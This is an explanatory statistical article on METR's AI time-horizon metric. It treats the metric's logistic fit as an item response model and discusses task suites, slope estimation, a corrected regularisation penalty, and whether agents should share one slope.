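# The AI time horizon fit as an item response model

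## Item response models and the data behind a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. An agent is an AI system together with the software that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. METR gives the agent a set of software tasks, records which ones it completes, and relates the results to how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the leading agents had doubled roughly every seven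 months since 2019.

Researchers estimate a time horizon with a statistical model rather than observing it directly. Kwa and colleagues took the idea for that model from item response theory, a set of methods that test designers use to score exams.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The number of questions a student gets right on a mathematics test depends on the questions as well as the student. Fourteen out of twenty is a better result on a hard test than on an easy one. Item response theory separates ability from difficulty by assigning each student an ability and each question (or "item") a difficulty on the same scale. It models the chance of a right answer as depending on the gap between them.

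A gap can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, and log-odds connect the two. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure; the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A student with an even chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds about 1.4, and at 20% the log-odds are about −1.4. The simplest item response model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised, sets the log-odds equal to ability minus difficulty:

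$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that student $j$ answers question $i$ correctly, $\theta_j$ is the student's ability and $b_i$ the question's difficulty. Solving for the probability gives

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty. A student of ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 3. This is called the one-parameter model because each question has only one number, its difficulty.

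It is a strict model. If one student is ahead of another, she is ahead by the same amount of log-odds on every question, and a question that is harder for one student is harder for all of them. Real questions are less orderly, and some separate strong students from weak ones much more sharply than others do. The two-parameter model therefore gives each question a slope as well, which testers call its discrimination:

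$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\beta_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With a slope of 2, a student one unit above the question's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a student one unit below it does so 12% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, those rates are 62% and 38%, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that it came from the stronger student.

Neither model leaves room for lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a student who knows nothing still gets one in four right, whereas the logistic curve falls towards zero. The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor $\gamma_i$:

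$$p_{ij} = \gamma_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\sigma\big(\beta_i(\theta_j - b_i)\big)$$

With a floor of 25%, a student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance instead of 50%.

In METR's application, agents replace students and tasks replace questions. Kwa and colleagues present their fit as a variant of the two-parameter model, with a slope for each agent instead of one for each question. They set the guessing floor to zero, although some of their shortest tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. They say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI systems. That is plausible, because only a very weak agent would have to guess on tasks this easy.

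### What the models take for granted

All of these models assume that one number is enough to describe a student. Suppose half the questions on a mathematics test are bare sums and half are long written problems. Anna calculates well but reads badly, while Ben reads well but calculates badly. Anna does better than Ben on the sums and worse on the written problems, and a model that gives each of them a single ability can't reproduce both results.

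Item response models also assume that the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A trick question can violate this assumption if weaker students give the obvious answer, which is right, while stronger students suspect a trap and choose a different one.

The analyst also chooses a link function, the S-shaped function that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability. The logistic curve is a conventional choice. Other S-shaped curves pass through 50% at the same point, and many differ from it mainly at the ends. For example, a student whose ability is five units above a question's difficulty fails about one time in 150 on the logistic curve, but about one time in 16 on the Cauchy curve. The Cauchy curve is one of several alternatives that METR (2026) tried in a research note on its modelling assumptions. The choice of curve matters to anyone who believes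 that good students sometimes slip on easy questions.

Local independence, the least intuitive of the four assumptions, means that results on different questions are unrelated once ability and difficulty are given. Across a whole class, answers to two questions are correlated because able students tend to get both right, but the model assumes no correlation among students of equal ability. Two questions about the same reading passage violate this assumption, because anyone who misread the passage is likely to miss both. An analyst who treats the two answers as independent counts one misreading twice and ends up more certain than the data warrant. Several attempts by one agent at the same task, or at closely similar tasks, may violate the assumption in the same way.

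### Difficulty from outside the test

An ordinary item response analysis estimates both abilities and difficulties from one table of right and wrong answers. The resulting scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. An ability of 1.3 therefore means something only in relation to the other students and questions in the table. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress from the research organisation Epoch AI, has this kind of scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, that this approach lets Epoch pool many different benchmarks but makes its index harder to interpret.

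Explanatory item response models bring in something that the analyst already knows about each question, and predict the difficulty from it:

$$b_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

For an arithmetic problem, $x_i$ might be the number of steps in the calculation. The function $f$ then describes how difficulty rises with the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the difficulty that the number of steps doesn't explain. Nguyen and Fithian fit a model of this type to METR's tasks, with human time as one of the known features. METR's own fit sets difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time and leaves out $\varepsilon_i$, so any two tasks that take people an hour count as equally hard. This is a strong simplification, and Kwa and colleagues themselves observe that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for AI systems.

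METR measures difficulty as the logarithm of a number of minutes. Ability sits on the same scale, so it is also in log minutes, and undoing the logarithm gives the time horizon. In an ordinary one-parameter analysis, a slope common to all questions carries no information, because the analyst can always rescale ability and difficulty to make it equal 1. Using log minutes fixes the scale, so the slope must be estimated from the data.

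Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile Framework for Reading, an American system, as a precedent for tying an abstract ability to an outside quantity. Lexile scores a text by its individual words and the length of its sentences, and places readers on the same scale so that a teacher can match a child with a book. The score ignores what the text is about, so a novel in short, plain sentences can be rated easy even if its themes are beyond a ten-year-old. Human time can fail as a measure of difficulty in the same way, because an hour of tedious file editing counts the same as an hour of hard thought.

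### The tasks and their human times

METR draws its tasks from three suites. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of single steps that programmers take many times a day, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (about three seconds for a person). HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is by far the broadest. Its tasks include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute) and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone (56 minutes). RE-Bench contains open-ended problems in machine learning research.

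| Suite | Fields | Human time | Tasks in 2025 | Tasks since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | Single steps of software work | 1 to 30 seconds | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning | 1 minute to 30 hours | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research engineering | 8 hours | 7 | 5 |
| Total | | | 170 | 228 |

The last column describes Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the collection that METR (2026) released in January of that year. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. Tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR has human timings for only 5 of those 31. Few tasks take between 15 seconds and four minutes, because most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. No task is longer than 30 hours. About 15% of the tasks are public. METR keeps the rest private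 to reduce the chance that AI systems train on them.

The 228 tasks belong to 79 task families, each containing 1 to 20 similar tasks. The tasks in one family, for instance, involve constructing crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can construct a three-by-three crossword has a good chance of constructing a five-by-five one, so ten tasks from one family provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks.

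For most tasks, the human time comes from timed attempts by professionals METR hires in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because completion times vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and because it better predicts the success of AI systems. For SWAA, one of the other two suites, METR's own staff timed the tasks with a web application precise enough for answers that take a second or two. For RE-Bench, people had eight hours to do as well as they could, so every task counts as eight hours long.

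When a task has no usable timing, an expert estimates how long it takes. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. Both the timings and the expert estimates are quite noisy, and both describe a worker who knows the field but not the project. METR's web page of current time horizon estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, suggests thinking of this worker as a new hire or a freelance contractor.

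### One row of the data

Agents generally get the same instructions and tools as the people did, and a program scores the result. The same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR has it try each task several times, and each attempt is called a run. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per agent and task. METR still gave eight as the typical number in March 2026, although its web page of estimates describes a procedure with six. At eight runs per task, the 26 AI systems in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis would produce about 47,000 results on the 228 tasks.

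Those results go into a table with one row per run. Here is a row for Claude Opus 4.6, a system that the company Anthropic released in February 2026:

| Agent | Task | Task family | Run | Human time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ai_rd_fix_embedding/main | ai_rd_fix_embedding | 1 | 480 minutes | 1 |

The task is from RE-Bench. The agent gets a text-prediction network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) have been scrambled, and has to restore as much of the network's performance as it can. Because an agent can succeed partially, METR converts the score to 1 or 0 using a threshold based on human performance. Opus 4.6 passed the threshold in every run, so all its rows for this task end in 1. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, passed in half of its runs, so half of its rows end in 1 and half in 0, all with the same 480 minutes.

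The table has no column for ability, which the fit has to estimate. It also has no column for release date, which METR needs only later, to plot the finished horizons against time.

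## METR's logistic fit, step by step

METR fits its table of runs one agent at a time. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues model the probability of success on a task as

$$p_{\text{success}}(\text{agent},\text{task}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{agent}}\,(\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\big)$$

Here $t_{\text{task}}$ is the human time, which is already in the table. The fit estimates the horizon $h_{\text{agent}}$ and the slope $\beta_{\text{agent}}$. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is $\sigma(0)$, or 50%, whatever the slope, so $h_{\text{agent}}$ is the 50% time horizon.

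The equation is easier to picture in terms of odds. With natural logarithms, which this section uses throughout unless it names another base, it becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

The odds of success are the ratio of the horizon to the task length, raised to the power $\beta$. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has odds of 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (a 67% chance of success) and 1 to 2 on a four-hour task (33%). With a slope of 0.5, its chances on the same two tasks would be 59% and 41%, because a shallower slope makes task length matter less.

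### Compared with the item response models

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare their equation with the two-parameter model. Both have the same form, but in METR's version two of the three terms work differently and the third gains a unit.

| Term | Two-parameter model | METR's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | $\theta_j$, estimated, on a scale without units | $\log h_{\text{agent}}$, estimated, in log minutes |
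| Difficulty | $b_i$, estimated from the answers | $\log t_{\text{task}}$, known before any agent runs |
| Slope | $\beta_i$, one per question | $\beta_{\text{agent}}$, one per agent |

METR supplies the difficulties itself, using human time in place of $b_i$. Its fit differs from a one-parameter model because each agent has its own slope, so the curves of two agents can cross. Suppose two agents both have a one-hour horizon, one with a slope of 0.6 and the other with a slope of 1. The first has a lower chance of success on a four-minute task (84% against 94%) but a higher chance on a four-hour task (30% against 20%). Which agent is better depends on the length of the task, so we can't rank them with a single number.

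METR's fit gives each agent a single slope for all tasks, which expresses how sharply that agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The fit therefore isn't a standard two-parameter model either, and *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis posted online, accordingly describes it as "almost" one. If all agents shared one slope, it would be a true one-parameter model.

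### What fixed difficulties buy, and what they cost

The most visible gain is that ability comes out in log minutes, so METR doesn't have to convert an abstract score into a task length.

METR also avoids a calibration stage, in which an analyst estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of many students. With that method, one student's score can shift when other students are added to the data. In METR's fit, each agent's horizon depends only on its own runs, which Kwa and colleagues count as an advantage. METR can therefore add a new agent without changing any earlier horizon.

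The horizon depends on the tasks used to estimate it, although a scale in minutes may suggest otherwise. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which included new tasks, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

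Fixing the difficulties also leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. For that data, a two-parameter model has to estimate 26 abilities, 228 difficulties and 228 slopes, or 482 numbers in total. METR's fit estimates 52, two for each AI system.

The drawback is that METR learns nothing about individual tasks from the agents' results. If every agent fails a 20-minute task, a two-parameter model would give that task a high difficulty estimate. In METR's fit, the task keeps the same difficulty as any other 20-minute task, and the failures lower the agents' estimated abilities instead. Kwa and colleagues note that they also can't use the item response measures of how much each task contributes to a test. Test designers use those measures to build short tests out of the most informative questions.

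### Finding the horizon and the slope

The fit looks for the pair $h$ and $\beta$ that makes the agent's actual results most probable. For one agent, METR maximises the weighted log-likelihood

$$\ell(h,\beta) = \sum_{t} w_t\,\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

The sum runs over all tasks. $S_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$, and $p_t$ is the probability of success that the equation predicts for that task. The weight $w_t$ reduces the influence of tasks from large families. Because $S_t$ is a share, a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with six.

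Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in three runs out of four, so that $S_t = 0.75$. If the curve predicts 75%, the expression in brackets equals −0.56, the highest value it can reach for this task. A prediction of 50% gives −0.69, and 99% gives −1.16. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every task at once, and the fit finds the values that give the highest total across tasks.

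The derivatives show how a single task pulls on the curve:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \log h} = \beta\sum_t w_t\,(S_t - p_t), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta} = \sum_t w_t\,(S_t - p_t)(\log h - \log t)$$

Both are zero at the best fit, so by the left-hand equation, the weighted total of predicted successes equals the weighted total of observed ones. If the agent does better than predicted overall, the fit lengthens the horizon until the totals match.

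The right-hand equation also weights each surprise by its distance from the horizon on the log scale. An unexpected failure on a three-second task therefore affects the slope much more than an equally unexpected failure on a task near the horizon. METR gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of very easy tasks where the curve predicted 99.9%. The fitted curve becomes shallower, which lowers the predictions for easy tasks and changes those for all the others too.

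Until March 2026 METR's calculation also included a penalty on the slope, which made all curves slightly too shallow.

### From the curve to any success level

Once the fit has found $h$ and $\beta$, the horizon for any other success level follows from the same equation. Taking log-odds on both sides gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\log h - \log t)$$

and solving for the task length gives

$$\log t = \log h + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

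At 50% the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns $h$. At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and a sixteenth if the slope is 0.5. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons in their original data, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

These values of $\beta$ hold only for natural logarithms. According to a forum post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, METR's code takes the logarithm of human time to base 2. Its fitted slope is therefore the drop in log-odds per doubling of task length, which is $\log 2$ (about 0.69) times the natural-log slope. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic system from early 2025, the post reports a base-2 slope of 0.70, which is 1.01 in natural logarithms. The formula above uses the natural-log slope, so a slope from METR's code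 has to be divided by $\log 2$ first.

The code fits a straight line to the log-odds, so it also returns an intercept instead of a horizon. The horizon is the task length at which the line crosses zero. For OpenAI's o1, the post lists an intercept of 2.70 and a base-2 slope of 0.51 (leaving out the minus sign). The line crosses zero at $2.70/0.51 \approx 5.3$ doublings of one minute, or $2^{5.3} \approx 39$ minutes, which is the horizon Kwa and colleagues report for o1.

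The same post offers a reason to expect slopes near 1. A Bradley–Terry model describes contests such as chess games, in which the odds of winning are the ratio of the two players' strengths. An agent's attempt at a task fits this model if the agent and the task each draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A longer task gets more draws, because it is more likely to contain an exceptionally hard step. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent's odds of winning are its number of draws divided by the task's. If the task's number of draws is proportional to its human time, this is METR's equation with a slope of exactly 1.

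For the 14 AI agents in the post, the slopes in natural logarithms range from 0.71 to 1.13, and most are somewhat below 1. The author suggests that errors in the human times flatten the curves. The argument explains why a logistic curve might fit at all, but it is rough and, as the author says, ignores failures on any step except the hardest.

### The curve for Claude Opus 4.6

METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. (METR's note gives a noise-adjusted value of 1 hour 16 minutes and describes it as 9% higher than the unadjusted one.) The two horizons determine the slope:

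$$\beta = \frac{\log 4}{\log(719/70)} \approx \frac{1.39}{2.33} \approx 0.6$$

With this slope, each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by about a third. On a four-minute task, the ratio of horizon to length is about 180, and raising it to the power 0.6 gives odds of roughly 22 to 1, or a success rate of 96%. On a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite, the ratio is 0.4 and the predicted success rate is 37%.

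The curve predicts that Opus 4.6 fails about one in 25 four-minute tasks and completes more than a third of the tasks that take a person most of a working week. The predicted success rate never comes close to zero within the range of METR's tasks. The data contain no task length at which Opus 4.6 almost always fails, and tasks of that length would constrain the right-hand side of the curve most.

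The formula yields a horizon for any success level, including levels that METR can't measure. For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds, but the suite has few tasks between 15 seconds and four minutes long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It explains on its web page of estimates that one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

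### Half of the tasks, or half of the runs

A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that the agent succeeds at each task in half of its runs, or that it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the others. The equation describes the first case, because it gives all tasks of the same length the same success probability.

METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs would succeed on only about one task in 64. GPT-5's horizon therefore mostly reflects how many tasks it can do, and much less how often it succeeds at a given one.

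This affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent's slope would be 1 if human time measured difficulty perfectly. Its 80% horizon would then be a quarter of its 50% horizon. Now suppose half of the tasks at every length are as hard for the agent as tasks four times longer, and the other half are as easy as tasks four times shorter. At the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, which still averages 50%. At a quarter of that length, it succeeds at 94% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, which averages only 72%. The average reaches 80% at about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so that is the new 80% horizon.

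The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* separates two meanings of an 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is for a randomly chosen task of that length. The post's author first claimed that METR reports roughly the typical horizon, which would make its 80% figures far too optimistic. METR researchers replied that their figures are closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so the variation in difficulty already makes the slope shallower. The post's author withdrew the claim but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition exactly.

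The METR researchers have the stronger argument in this exchange. A curve fitted to the pooled results estimates average success at each task length, provided that its shape is about right. This also means that METR's slope reflects both how quickly an agent's success falls as tasks become harder and how poorly human time measures that difficulty.

### Which tasks determine the horizon

Tasks differ greatly in how much they contribute to the estimate of $h$. For a single run, with $S$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $\log h$ is $\beta(S-p)$. A success pulls the estimate up and a failure pulls it down, and a surprising result pulls harder than an expected one. Statisticians call the variance of this pull the Fisher information. The higher it is, the more precisely the data determine the estimate. Since $S$ has variance $p(1-p)$,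 the information from one run is

$$I(\log h) = \beta^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. A run is therefore most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict, which is the case for tasks as long as the horizon. For Opus 4.6, leaving family weights aside, the values are:

| Human time | Predicted success | Information, compared with a task at the horizon |
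|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 99.7% | 1% |
| 4 minutes | 96% | 17% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 100% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 93% |

The 66 SWAA tasks together carry about as much information on this horizon as one or two 12-hour tasks. This agrees with METR's finding that leaving out the SWAA tasks changed the estimated horizons by less than 10%.

In METR's fit, the information a task provides depends only on its length, so two eight-hour tasks are always equally informative, apart from their family weights. A two-parameter model would distinguish them by their slopes, but Kwa and colleagues gave up this information about individual tasks.

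A steeper slope concentrates the information around the horizon. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a one-hour task would provide 28% of the maximum information with a slope of 1, compared with 61% at Opus 4.6's slope. The maximum would also be nearly three times higher with a slope of 1, because it grows with the square of $\beta$. Horizons are therefore harder to measure for agents with shallow curves.

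Kwa and colleagues conclude, without using the formula, that measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks of about that length. For long horizons such tasks are expensive, because people have to spend days on them and the results often need grading by hand. The 2025 suite already had few tasks near the horizons of the best agents. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that the suite had only six samples between two and four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was about an hour, failed all six. The post shows that these failures pulled the model's fitted curve well below its actual success rate on tasks of half an hour to two hours.

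Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If each were exactly at the horizon of Opus 4.6 and supplied one independent result, the standard error of $\log h$ would be $2/(\beta\sqrt{31})$, or about 0.6, even if METR knew the slope exactly. That is a factor of 1.8 in either direction. The shorter tasks and the repeated runs add some information.

However, METR doesn't know the slope, and for an agent near the end of the suite, the slope and the horizon depend heavily on each other. Most of the evidence on Opus 4.6 comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, so the fit has to extrapolate from them to the point where success falls to 50%. Suppose we knew only that the agent succeeds at 81% of one-hour tasks. The curve would then reach 50% at about 12 hours with a slope of 0.6, but at less than four and a half hours with a slope of 1.

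## One slope per agent or one for all

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made every agent's success curve too flat. Its calculation hadn't maximised the log-likelihood alone. For each agent, it had maximised

$$C\sum_{t} w_t\,\big[S_t \log p_t + (1-S_t)\log(1-p_t)\big] \;-\; \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The sum is the weighted log-likelihood. $\beta^2$ is a penalty that grows as the curve gets steeper, and $C$ sets the weight of the data relative to that penalty. Statisticians call this regularisation and use it to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. The penalty pulls the slope towards zero, at which an agent would do as well on 30-hour tasks as on three-second ones. Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's research note on its modelling assumptions, saw no good reason to pull the slope in that direction.

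### How the penalty moved the horizons

At the penalised optimum, the derivative with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$C\sum_t w_t\,(S_t-p_t)(\log h-\log t) = 2\beta$$

The penalty makes the right-hand side positive instead of zero, so the sum must be positive too. On balance, then, the agent does better than predicted on tasks shorter than its horizon and worse than predicted on longer ones. A steeper curve would fit the data better, but the penalty keeps the fitted slope shallower.

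The penalty doesn't contain $h$, so the weighted total of predicted successes still has to equal the observed total. A flatter curve predicts fewer successes on short tasks and more on long ones, and the horizon shifts until the totals match again. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so flattening its curve removes more predicted successes than it adds, and the horizon has to lengthen. Most of the tasks are longer than a weak agent's horizon, so its horizon gets shorter.

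For small changes in slope, the curve turns about a fixed point, which is the average log length of the tasks, with the most weight on tasks whose outcome is hard to predict. Suppose this point lies at two hours for a strong agent, where it succeeds 70% of the time, and at four minutes for a weak agent, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Here is what happens when both slopes fall from 0.65 to 0.60:

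| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 7.4 hours → 8.2 hours | 52 minutes → 49 minutes |
| Weak agent | 65 seconds → 58 seconds | 7.7 seconds → 5.8 seconds |

METR reports the same pattern in its real results. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowered those of weak ones. It had also generally lowered 80% horizons, especially for earlier agents. The correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR left the penalty in its code for convenience but raised $C$ from 10 to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

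Kwa and colleagues had checked their original results against different strengths of regularisation and found that the growth trend hardly changed. This is consistent with the later correction, because the horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2's two seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and an error of a quarter is only a third of one doubling. Their check also came before the agents that the penalty affected most. The best agent at the time, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of under two hours, so the suite still had longer tasks to constrain its fitted curve.

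### Parallel curves and crossing curves

Shrinking the slopes toward their average might work better than shrinking them toward zero. If an agent's own results gave little information about its slope, the estimate would then rely more on the other agents' results. Barry tried this and found that predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as he shrank the slopes more strongly. He therefore gave all agents the same slope, $\beta$ in METR's equation. On a log time scale, the success curves then have the same shape and differ only in horizontal position. They never cross, so an agent with a longer 50% horizon has a better chance at every task length. The 80% horizon is also the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every agent, $4^{-1/\beta}$.

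With separate slopes, two agents can swap places. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public data with one slope per agent. The fitted values for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro imply the following:

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| 50% horizon | 241 minutes | 218 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 42 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Success on 10-minute tasks | 93% | 96% |
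| Success on one-hour tasks | 75% | 79% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 37% | 31% |

GPT-5 ranks higher by the 50% horizon and Gemini 3 Pro by the 80% horizon. Setting the two log-odds equal gives the length at which the curves cross:

$$\log t^{*} = \frac{\beta_1 \log h_1 - \beta_2 \log h_2}{\beta_1 - \beta_2}$$

For these two agents, $t^{*}$ is about two and a half hours. If the slopes are right, Gemini 3 Pro is the better choice for shorter tasks and GPT-5 for longer ones.

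The differences in slope between agents may not be real. The differences in predicted success are small, and Zhao gives no confidence intervals for the slopes. The estimates also depend heavily on the tasks. On METR's 2025 suite, Zhao's slope for GPT-5 is 1.11, which would put its 80% horizon at 29% of its 50% horizon. On Time Horizon 1.1, the slope is 0.79 and the fraction is 17%. Three other agents are among the strongest on both suites, and their curves are also flatter on the newer one. An agent's slope therefore depends partly on the suite, and a difference between two agents could easily come from a handful of tasks.

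### Predicting held-out tasks

A fair test of whether agents need their own slopes compares the two models on results left out of the fitting. On the data used for fitting, separate slopes always reach at least as high a likelihood as a shared slope, because they include it as a special case.

Barry used leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each agent and each task family, such as the crossword puzzles, he removed all of the agent's runs on that family and fitted the model to the remaining data. He then predicted the agent's success on each removed task and compared the predictions with the actual results. He removed whole families because an agent's results on some tasks in a family would partly reveal its results on the others.

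He scored the predictions with two error measures. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between predicted and observed success. Binary cross-entropy is the average of $-\log$ of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model predicts a 90% chance of success and the agent fails, the squared error is 0.81 and the cross-entropy is 2.3. If it predicts 99.9% and the agent fails, the squared error rises only to 1.00, while the cross-entropy rises to 6.9.

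The shared-slope fit had lower error on both measures than the separate-slope fit or any other success curve in the note. Barry concluded that the noise added by estimating a slope for each agent outweighs the benefit.

One detail of the procedure slightly favours the shared slope. When Barry removed one agent's runs on a family, the other agents' runs on it stayed in the data, where they could influence a shared slope but not one fitted to a single agent. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this in their replication by dividing the 79 families into five groups and predicting each group from a fit to the other four, so no agent's results on a held-out family entered the fit. The shared slope still did better on 11 of 12 measures (four scores, each under three task weightings).

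The shared slope won on every measure except the accuracy of horizons near the 50% level with all tasks weighted equally. That score tests something close to the number METR publishes, but the shared slope won on the same score under both other weightings. All 12 measures use the same runs, so the 11 wins are much weaker evidence than wins in 11 separate experiments would be. Nguyen and Fithian don't report the margins. They still adopted the shared slope as the baseline for their own models, which is reasonable because two different ways of holding out data agreed.

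A shared slope can do better in cross-validation even if agents' true slopes differ. Suppose the true slopes typically differ from the average by 0.1, but the data only let us estimate each one to within 0.2. Using the average for every agent then gives the smaller error. The cross-validation result shows that METR has too few tasks to measure the differences usefully, and a larger suite could favor separate slopes.

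### What changes for the strongest agents

The choice makes a large difference for Claude Opus 4.6. Figures in METR's note imply that switching from its own slope to a shared one lowers its 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 36 minutes. Its own slope is about 0.6, and the shared slope implied by these figures is about 0.84.

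The two curves cross at about three and a half hours, where both predict a success rate of 68%. They differ for shorter and longer tasks, and the suite has few longer tasks to test which curve is right. Agents with half-hour horizons have plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons, so their curves are much better constrained. Using a shared slope amounts to assuming that success falls as steeply for Opus 4.6 as for those agents.

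That assumption might be wrong. In Zhao's fits, the three agents with the longest horizons (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex) also have the flattest curves among the ten strongest on Time Horizon 1.1. Task length may matter less to newer agents, or their curves may look flat because no tasks are long enough for their success rates to fall very far. Cross-validation can't distinguish between these explanations, because it can only hold out tasks that exist, and none is longer than 30 hours.

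Errors in the human times are another reason to distrust the flat curves. When METR simulated such errors and corrected for them, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 36% with its own slope, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but by only 6% with the shared slope, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, but it removes most of the disagreement between the fits, mostly by lowering the separate-slope estimate.

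### If agents do differ in reliability

With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a chart of 80% horizons adds no information to a chart of 50% horizons. At a slope of 0.84, that fraction is a little under a fifth. In Zhao's separate fits, it ranges from about a quarter for Gemini 3 Pro to a tenth for Opus 4.6. If that range were real, the shared slope would make Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost twice as long as it should be relative to its 50% horizon. That error would matter to someone choosing an agent for work that has to succeed most of the time.

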